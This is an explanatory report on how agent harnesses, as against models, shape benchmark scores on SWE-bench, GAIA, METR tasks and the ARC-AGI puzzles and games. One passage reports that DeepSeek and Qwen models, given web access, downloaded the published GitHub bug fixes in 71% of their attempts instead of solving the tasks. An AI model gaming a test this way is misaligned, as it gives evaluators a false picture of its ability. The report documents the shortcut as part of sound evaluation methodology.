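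A given set of components can still limit how well a system performs, because agents running the same model may all make a mistake that no verifier in the system detects.

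## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the harness

In the atlas test, a newer model raised the score more than a team of older agents did. Leaderboards rarely allow this comparison, because a new entry often changes both the model and the harness. To separate the two effects, evaluators have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Two designs and a split of the variance

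Evaluators can run every model under the same harness on the same tasks. This ranks the models fairly under that harness, but the ranking might differ under another. In a factorial design, they run every model under every harness, which shows how far the ranking depends on the harness. This takes more runs, since five models and five harnesses make 25 combinations.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran such a grid on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. These are the percentages of 445 tasks that two of their models solved in the first run under two commercial or open-source coding harnesses:

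| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.9 |

DeepSeek scores 8.7 points higher than Qwen on average across the two harnesses. Claude Code scores 4.0 points higher than OpenCode on average across the two models, but that average describes neither model well. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode lowers Qwen's score by 8.1 points and raises DeepSeek's by 0.2. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the harness's effect depends on the model.

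The score of model $m$ under harness $h$ in one run can be written as

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the model's effect, $\beta_h$ the harness's effect, $\gamma_{mh}$ the interaction and $\varepsilon$ the variation between repeated runs. If every combination has the same number of runs, the variances of these terms add up to the total variance. In the table, the model accounts for 70% of the variance, the harness for 14% and the interaction for 16%. With a single run per combination, the interaction also absorbs the noise.

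Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the notation $B(M,H)$, summarize a grid with two averages. Harness variance, HV, is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance, MV, is the variance across models under one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that

$$\overline{HV} = V_H + V_{MH}, \qquad \overline{MV} = V_M + V_{MH}$$

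where $V_M$, $V_H$ and $V_{MH}$ are the variances due to the model, the harness and the interaction. The interaction counts in both averages, so HV exceeds MV exactly when the harness's own effect exceeds the model's.

### A ratio of 7.8

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They tested this with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to preserve its mix of difficulty. They ran each combination of model and harness twice, with at most 50 steps per task.

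They built three harnesses. The minimal one kept the whole history in order, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarized older steps, retrieved relevant ones, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after failures. The full one also had the model check its work at every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. These are the average percentages of tasks solved:

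| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Gap between best and worst model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Average HV was 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average MV of 2.37. The run records suggest that the full harness helped by more often catching failed edits and fixes that broke other tests. Under the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of relevant information or broke something else.

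The ratio depends heavily on which models are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose these three because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and they limit their claim to such models. This choice makes MV small from the start, while the harnesses were designed to differ. If Kimi had scored 20 points lower under every harness, HV would be the same, but MV would be about 104 and the ratio would fall to 0.18.

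Even the full harness may have been fairly weak. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the tasks with it, while Guo and colleagues list the same model at 78.2% on the whole benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a public harness of roughly 100 lines. The comparison is loose because the settings differed and Zhang and colleagues limited the number of steps and the length of replies. Still, their experiment may mostly show how much repairs improve a poor harness.

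### Could the gaps between the models be chance?

In the 3 × 3 grid, two runs of the same combination never differed by more than one task in 100, so the gaps between models look repeatable. For example, GPT-5.4 beat Kimi by three tasks under the minimal harness in both runs.

Zhang and colleagues' paired runs typically differed by only 0.8 points, which is unusually steady. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 6–8% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. If seven tasks in 100 change, each equally likely to go either way, the total typically moves by √7, or about 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues' pairs may therefore understate how much the scores would vary in further runs.

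The selection of tasks adds more uncertainty. Suppose two equally good models get different results on 16 of the 100 tasks. This is a reasonable guess, because Liu and Han found that changing the model altered the outcome of 26% of the hardest tasks, and the share is probably lower on the rest, where reruns altered about half as many outcomes. If each of the 16 differences is equally likely to favour either model, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √16, or four points. Among three equally good models, the gap between best and worst would then average 4.8 points. The observed gaps were 3.0, 2.5 and 5.0 points, so chance in which tasks were selected could explain all of them.

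Zhang and colleagues also report that a pair of models swapped places between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons. With three harnesses, six is the maximum, but random rankings would produce six swaps 47% of the time, so the swaps are weak evidence of an interaction between model and harness.

The harness effect is less likely to be noise. Under the same assumption, gains of 8.5 to 13 points are two to three standard deviations, and all three models improved at both steps. The experiment is good evidence that better context handling and checking helped these models. The 7.8 figure is much less informative because its denominator may be mostly noise.

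### Grids with more varied models

Model upgrades also produce large gains when the harness stays the same. Guo and colleagues collected public results for SWE-bench Verified. In the "SWE-agent with tools" harness, scores rose from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% for Opus 4. In mini-SWE-agent, they rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.6% for GPT-5.5. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Codex harness scored 49.6% with GPT-5 and 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

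In the same survey, 20 models had Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. But different teams submitted these results, with different prompts and budgets. The gap also tends to widen as more teams submit entries, even if the harnesses are equally good.

Wang, Zhao and Ding avoided these problems by running every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in patient records and resolving insurance denials. Averaged over four types of task, the model explained 58% of the variance in scores, the harness 12%, the interaction between them 12% and repeated runs 18%. The models had between 26 and 120 billion parameters, so these shares may not apply to a group of similar frontier models.

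In this grid, the ratio also depends on which models are included. Across all five models, HV divided by MV was between 0.18 and 0.64 for every type of task. For questions about long patient histories, it rose from 0.64 to 1.45 when the calculation included only three of the models. The tasks and harnesses were the same, but leaving out two models changed whether the model or the harness mattered more.

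### Comparing commercial coding products

Harnesses in daily use have had months of engineering, so they may differ less from each other than a minimal harness differs from a repaired one. Liu and Han tested this by running seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They split SWE-bench Verified into its 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, 445 of which they could score, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

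No harness was consistently best. On the hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the lead with the remaining model. On the other tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model altered 26%.

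Scores did differ between harnesses for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. It did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit, and 34 runs ended that way, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, so truncated replies probably explain part of the gap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks but less than two points higher on the rest.

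The harnesses often differed more in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks.

METR, a research organization, found similar results for longer tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR used ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. For GPT-5 it used Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

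When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The comparison may slightly favour METR's harnesses, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are also meant for users who check on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

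Studies disagree on whether changing the harness changes the ranking of models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order on AI research tasks under Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's own harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that rankings could reverse within a benchmark. Reversals are more likely when models' scores are close, and one run is not enough to tell a real reversal from noise.

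### When the harness makes a large difference

The harness matters most when it prevents the model from using information, tools or its own answer. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a context window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two settings of one harness. The first kept the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first setting and 72 with the second.

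This problem is less common with ordinary context windows. In Wang, Zhao and Ding's main tests, the harnesses summarized the history in only 2–5% of runs. A bigger problem was that many runs ended without a usable answer. On clinical calculations and questions about patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Low scores were therefore often due to missing answers, which are weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

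In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published predictions before running the tests. One harness was a ReAct loop, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

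More capable models do not reliably depend less on the harness, although Starace had predicted they would. Among Anthropic's models, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the harness. For GPT-5.5 the gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

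The 28-point figure has two weaknesses. It leaves out attempts interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's service, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning harnesses shared a set of tools and had almost the same effect on Opus. Tools are part of the harness, so the gap is still a harness effect, but better tools may explain it just as well as better planning.

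In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, using the four harnesses supplied with it. Switching harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking. However, with only 15 tasks per combination and one run each, the largest change amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

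Some gaps between harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, are too large for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a harness for programming, and 34% with a generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, so the gap was 17 tasks for each model. A score from a general-purpose harness can therefore greatly understate what a model can do with an interface suited to programming.

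Hardy and colleagues used the leaderboard's 29,923 runs to estimate how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same $n$ tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ from some tasks suiting some models better than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ from the interaction between model and harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. They are imprecise because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

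As the number of tasks $n$ grows, the terms divided by $n$ shrink toward zero but $\sigma_{MA}^2$ remains, so adding tasks cannot correct for testing too few harnesses. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of the leaderboard's model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues also found that harnesses often change which tasks an agent solves more than how many. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. Liu and Han found no such pattern with two Qwen models. Of 12 hard tasks that only one of two harnesses solved in each round, only five were solved by the same harness both times. Twelve tasks are too few to settle the matter, and coding products are probably more alike than the leaderboard's generalist and specialist harnesses.

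### When a score is a lower bound on ability

Suppose a claim about a model's ability allows a set of harnesses $\mathcal{H}$, such as all general-purpose ones. The model's ability can then be defined as its best score under any of them:

$$A(M) = \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} B(M,H) \ge B(M,H_0)$$

A score under any allowed harness $H_0$ is a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may score higher under another harness. A low score therefore does not show that the model is incapable. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was a very loose bound, since the model scored almost 100% under another harness.

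A benchmark score reflects the model's ability only if the harness leaves the relevant work to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The standard harness handled retries, duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

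The scoring was faulty too, because it gave invented records the same marks as correct ones. When the models had to do the work themselves and the scoring checked the records, average scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The high scores under the standard harness were therefore not a lower bound on what these models could do. Llama scored zero because it submitted an empty result when it had to do everything, but that was not an upper bound on its ability, since it retrieved about 83% of the records with a harness that handled some of the routine work.

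For a score to be meaningful, the system must also have solved the tasks in the intended way. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published bug fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

Luck can also make a score higher than the model's true ability. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will then be about three points too high on average. Rerunning the top-scoring harness on new tasks removes this bias.

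Evaluators cannot rank models from lower bounds on their scores. If one model can solve at least 60% of the tasks and another at least 50%, the second may still be better with a harness that suits it. To rank models, evaluators need to test them all with the same locked harness or run a grid that pairs every model with every harness. A ranking from a locked harness holds only for that harness. To argue that a model cannot do a task, evaluators need serious attempts with several different harnesses, and even then a better harness may appear later.

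### What evaluators should disclose

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require entries to report the model, the harness version, an identifier for the test environment and the dataset version. Zhang and colleagues propose a longer "Harness Card" that covers time and step limits, tools and their error messages, context management, rules for retrying and stopping, logs, output checks, and permissions, including any human approval.

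This information helps others reproduce a score, but it does not show how much the harness contributed. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models under two harnesses on the same tasks. Liu and Han add that anyone who reports a difference between harnesses should also report a rerun of the same model and harness. In one of their runs on 445 tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but in the previous run all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another.

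Small differences between harnesses are also hard to detect without many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a five-point difference four times in five. Many published gains from new harnesses are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than five.

The most useful thing to disclose with a claim about a model's ability is a list of the decisions the harness made for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues would allow such a claim only if the model made every decision the benchmark is supposed to test and the scoring separated correct from incorrect work. If the harness made some of those decisions, evaluators can have the model make them instead or report the result as a score for the whole system.

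## ARC puzzles: one model, very different scores

ARC Prize publishes two scores for the same model on the same games, each using a different harness. Researchers have also spent years building their own harnesses for its puzzles, so the record of what one model can score in different systems is unusually full.

### Grids and games

François Chollet designed the first set of ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with red. The solver has to apply that rule to one more grid. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*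 (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its third test, people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they reject a game if a million random moves complete any level after the first.

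Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and a further 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

Scores depend on the number of actions. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the testers who finished it, for example the third-lowest count out of five. An AI that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

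$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. In official runs, ARC Prize saves money by stopping an agent at five times the median human count, so the agent that needed 100 actions would score zero. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

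A score of 100% is therefore a high standard. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes a harness he built in 2024 that had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

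The harness gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, because the model often misread the colours in pictures of grids. The text listed connected shapes and, where the grid kept its size, the cells that changed. The prompt also contained worked examples of careful reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand, one set for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest. GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program to apply it. The harness repeated this about 5,000 times per puzzle and ran every program on the example pairs.

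Next, the harness showed GPT-4o how the output of the 12 most promising programs differed from the correct grids, and the model wrote about 3,000 revised programs. Finally, the harness collected the programs that reproduced all the examples, ran them on the test grid and submitted the three most common answers.

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
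| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts, then revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

These scores come from 100 puzzles in the public test set, so the standard error is about five points. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first. Revision repaired about a fifth of the remaining failures, a better result than most of the self-reviews described earlier. Here the model had outside feedback, because it could compare its program's output with the correct output.

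GPT-4o alone scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The two figures probably come from different sets of puzzles, but the harness clearly made a large difference. It was also task-specific, since Greenblatt spent about six days adapting it to ARC. Forum readers disputed whether the system was an "LLM solution". The model was still essential, because a few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one.

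### Search inside the model

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and cost about $4,560 per puzzle at list prices, compared with $26 for the smaller one. The score rose by only about 1.6 points per doubling of computation, although there was less room for improvement than in Greenblatt's case.

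Chollet could only speculate about how o3 worked, but he suggested that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which were promising. If so, o3 did in text roughly what Greenblatt's harness had done with Python, but without running any program to check the result. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

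Techniques used around a model can later become part of the model itself. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting method that outsiders applied to existing models, before OpenAI trained models to do it. ARC Prize expects other general ideas from harnesses to be built into commercial models in the same way.

Harnesses still helped on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed the best commercial model at 37.6% and the best harness built around one at 54%. A harness from the company Poetiq resembled Greenblatt's. It had a model write a program for each puzzle, ran and repaired the program, and combined several independent attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

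### Why ARC Prize refused task-specific harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Models had no tools in the official test. Their instructions were to win the game and reply with the next action, and included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

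ARC Prize gave two main reasons for keeping the harness so simple. First, anyone who has studied the public games can build the answers into a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Second, a harness can contain general advice about ARC games, or just a well-chosen set of tools, and its score then partly measures the intelligence of the person who designed it. The human testers had no such preparation, and ARC Prize argues that a future general AI should not need it either.

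ARC Prize supported this position with an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One of these, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, so problems with either don't explain its 0% on TR87 without the harness. ARC Prize also concluded that performance with engineered harnesses "does not translate to unseen environments", which goes too far because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness worked on that unfamiliar game but failed on another. A separate harness that Symbolica (2026) published in March had similar results, scoring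 69% on TR87, 0.2% on BP35 and 36% over all the public games. BP35 may have been too hard for the models of the time.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best semi-private score under the official harness, at 7.8%. OpenAI examined some of the model's games and found that it spent a long time on each move but made little progress. The company traced much of this to two features of the harness.

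The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the record of past moves and any brief notes the model had written. If Sol worked out on move 12 that a blue block opens the blue door, it had to work that out again on move 13 unless its notes included the rule. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost the moves from which it had learned the rules.

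OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every move. These settings contain no information about ARC, and OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI changed both settings together for its headline result, so that result does not show how much each contributed.

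The Decoder reported that this put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, but the comparison is doubtful because the two scores probably come from different sets of games. OpenAI tested Sol on the public games. Opus 5's score seems to come from the semi-private games, since The Decoder describes it as four times the previous record, and the semi-private record was 7.8%. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If the same proportion held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games and trail Opus 5.

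Chollet replied with the rule described earlier, which bars harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general-purpose settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as reports state the settings and the cost.

The rule clearly permits retained reasoning and compaction. It is harder to apply to a Python session, which is a general tool but also very convenient for modelling a grid. *ARC-AGI-3* counts even the choice of tools as a possible way to tailor a harness to the test.

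### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Independent developers did not have to follow Chollet's rule on the public games, and their scores soon approached 100%. In many of their harnesses, the model writes a program that simulates the game. The model predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with the next frame and corrects the program when they differ. Once the program is accurate, the model can test plans in it without penalty, because the score counts only actions in the real game.

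*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a simple harness of this kind. NVIDIA's previous system used six specialized agents, 1,821 lines of prompts and a 4,690-line program for checking predictions against past moves. The new system used a single agent, which had a 50-line guide and had to attach a prediction to each batch of actions.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a similar approach in a harness called Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol now has scores on the same 25 games under four harnesses:

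| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's single agent | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol scored below 80%, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. A player trying a game for the first time would not know the score or get another attempt. The model also mattered a great deal in NVIDIA's harness, where the older GPT-5.5 reached only 50.2%.

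Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that another NVIDIA harness, AVO, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents reached 99.95% with the same model and ordinary tools. Its harness wrote the current board to one text file and the game's history to another, and Opus 5 searched the history and wrote scripts to analyse it. Such teams can run only the public games themselves.

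By then, the public games had been online for months, and developers could adjust their harnesses until they worked. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own system and calls the private games the "decisive test" of whether its tools work on ARC games in general or have adapted to the public ones.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

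When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "provider adapter" also kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, as in OpenAI's experiment. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
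|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best result with the adapter cost 28% less than the best result with the standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. With the standard harness, lower effort mostly made runs more expensive, probably because a model that plays badly takes more turns.

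With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness preserves. The adapter raised the score by 61 points even at the "none" setting, where there should be little private reasoning to keep, so much of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the rest of the record.

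*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. Under the standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra raised the semi-private score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The article's title is misleading, because the better model accounts for more than half of the total increase when the steps are taken in that order. Without a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, nobody can calculate the interaction between model and harness.

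The adapter supplied no strategy for the games, so Astra had to discover the rules itself. It recorded objects, positions and plans in a compact notation it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving two coloured mechanisms. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even after AI could finish the games.

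Astra was still far more expensive than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

### The December results and the offline winners

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these ARC-AGI-3 scores for the newest commercial models:

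| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by about 20 points with the standard harness but by less than three with the adapter. The gap shrinks partly because neither model can score above 100%. The standard harness now distinguishes models better, although the adapter is closer to how customers use the models.

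ARC Prize also runs competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot call a commercial model, but entrants may tailor them to ARC. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

Tufa Labs had already won a prize in June with a system called The Duck (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on the contest's hardware. Its harness gave the model a live Python session with the state of the game stored in variables. The model could look at the board as an image, as text or one region at a time. It wrote code to analyse the board, took an action, examined the result and repeated the process.

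The Duck dropped its oldest messages when the context window filled up, a practice OpenAI had blamed for some of Sol's failures. However, variables in a live Python session remain available after the messages that created them are dropped. The team reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse and that most of the gains came from better base models and from giving the model images. The third-placed system in June also had software for proposing and ranking several actions, but it scored highest with all of it turned off.

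The winning system in December may have differed from The Duck. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives a more recent description of a leading entry. It ran in Codex and used an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit the hardware. For each game, the agent tested its ideas with short series of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, which remained available when the context window filled up. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one graphics processor. That score is from the leaderboard Kaggle displays during the contest, not the final private ranking. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

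Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% on the private games is better evidence about harnesses than the near-perfect public scores, because the team could not study those games. It shows that a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 can work on unfamiliar games, contrary to ARC Prize's conclusion in March. Tailoring a harness to ARC games may still not improve performance on any other task.

### What the results reveal about the models and the test

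Under ARC Prize's minimal harness, the best semi-private score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, and in December the best standard score was 81.2%. Harness engineering by outsiders cannot explain this rise, so the models improved. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. Developers can generate huge numbers of ARC-like tasks and train on them, and ARC Prize believes this happened with the two older tests, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. ARC Prize designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones so that such training would be less useful.

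The early scores also understated what some models could do. Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. Astra's adapter is a general-purpose harness, so 99.9% is the better measure of whether the model can learn these games. The 62.7% score measures only how well Astra plays when it has to write down everything it will need later.

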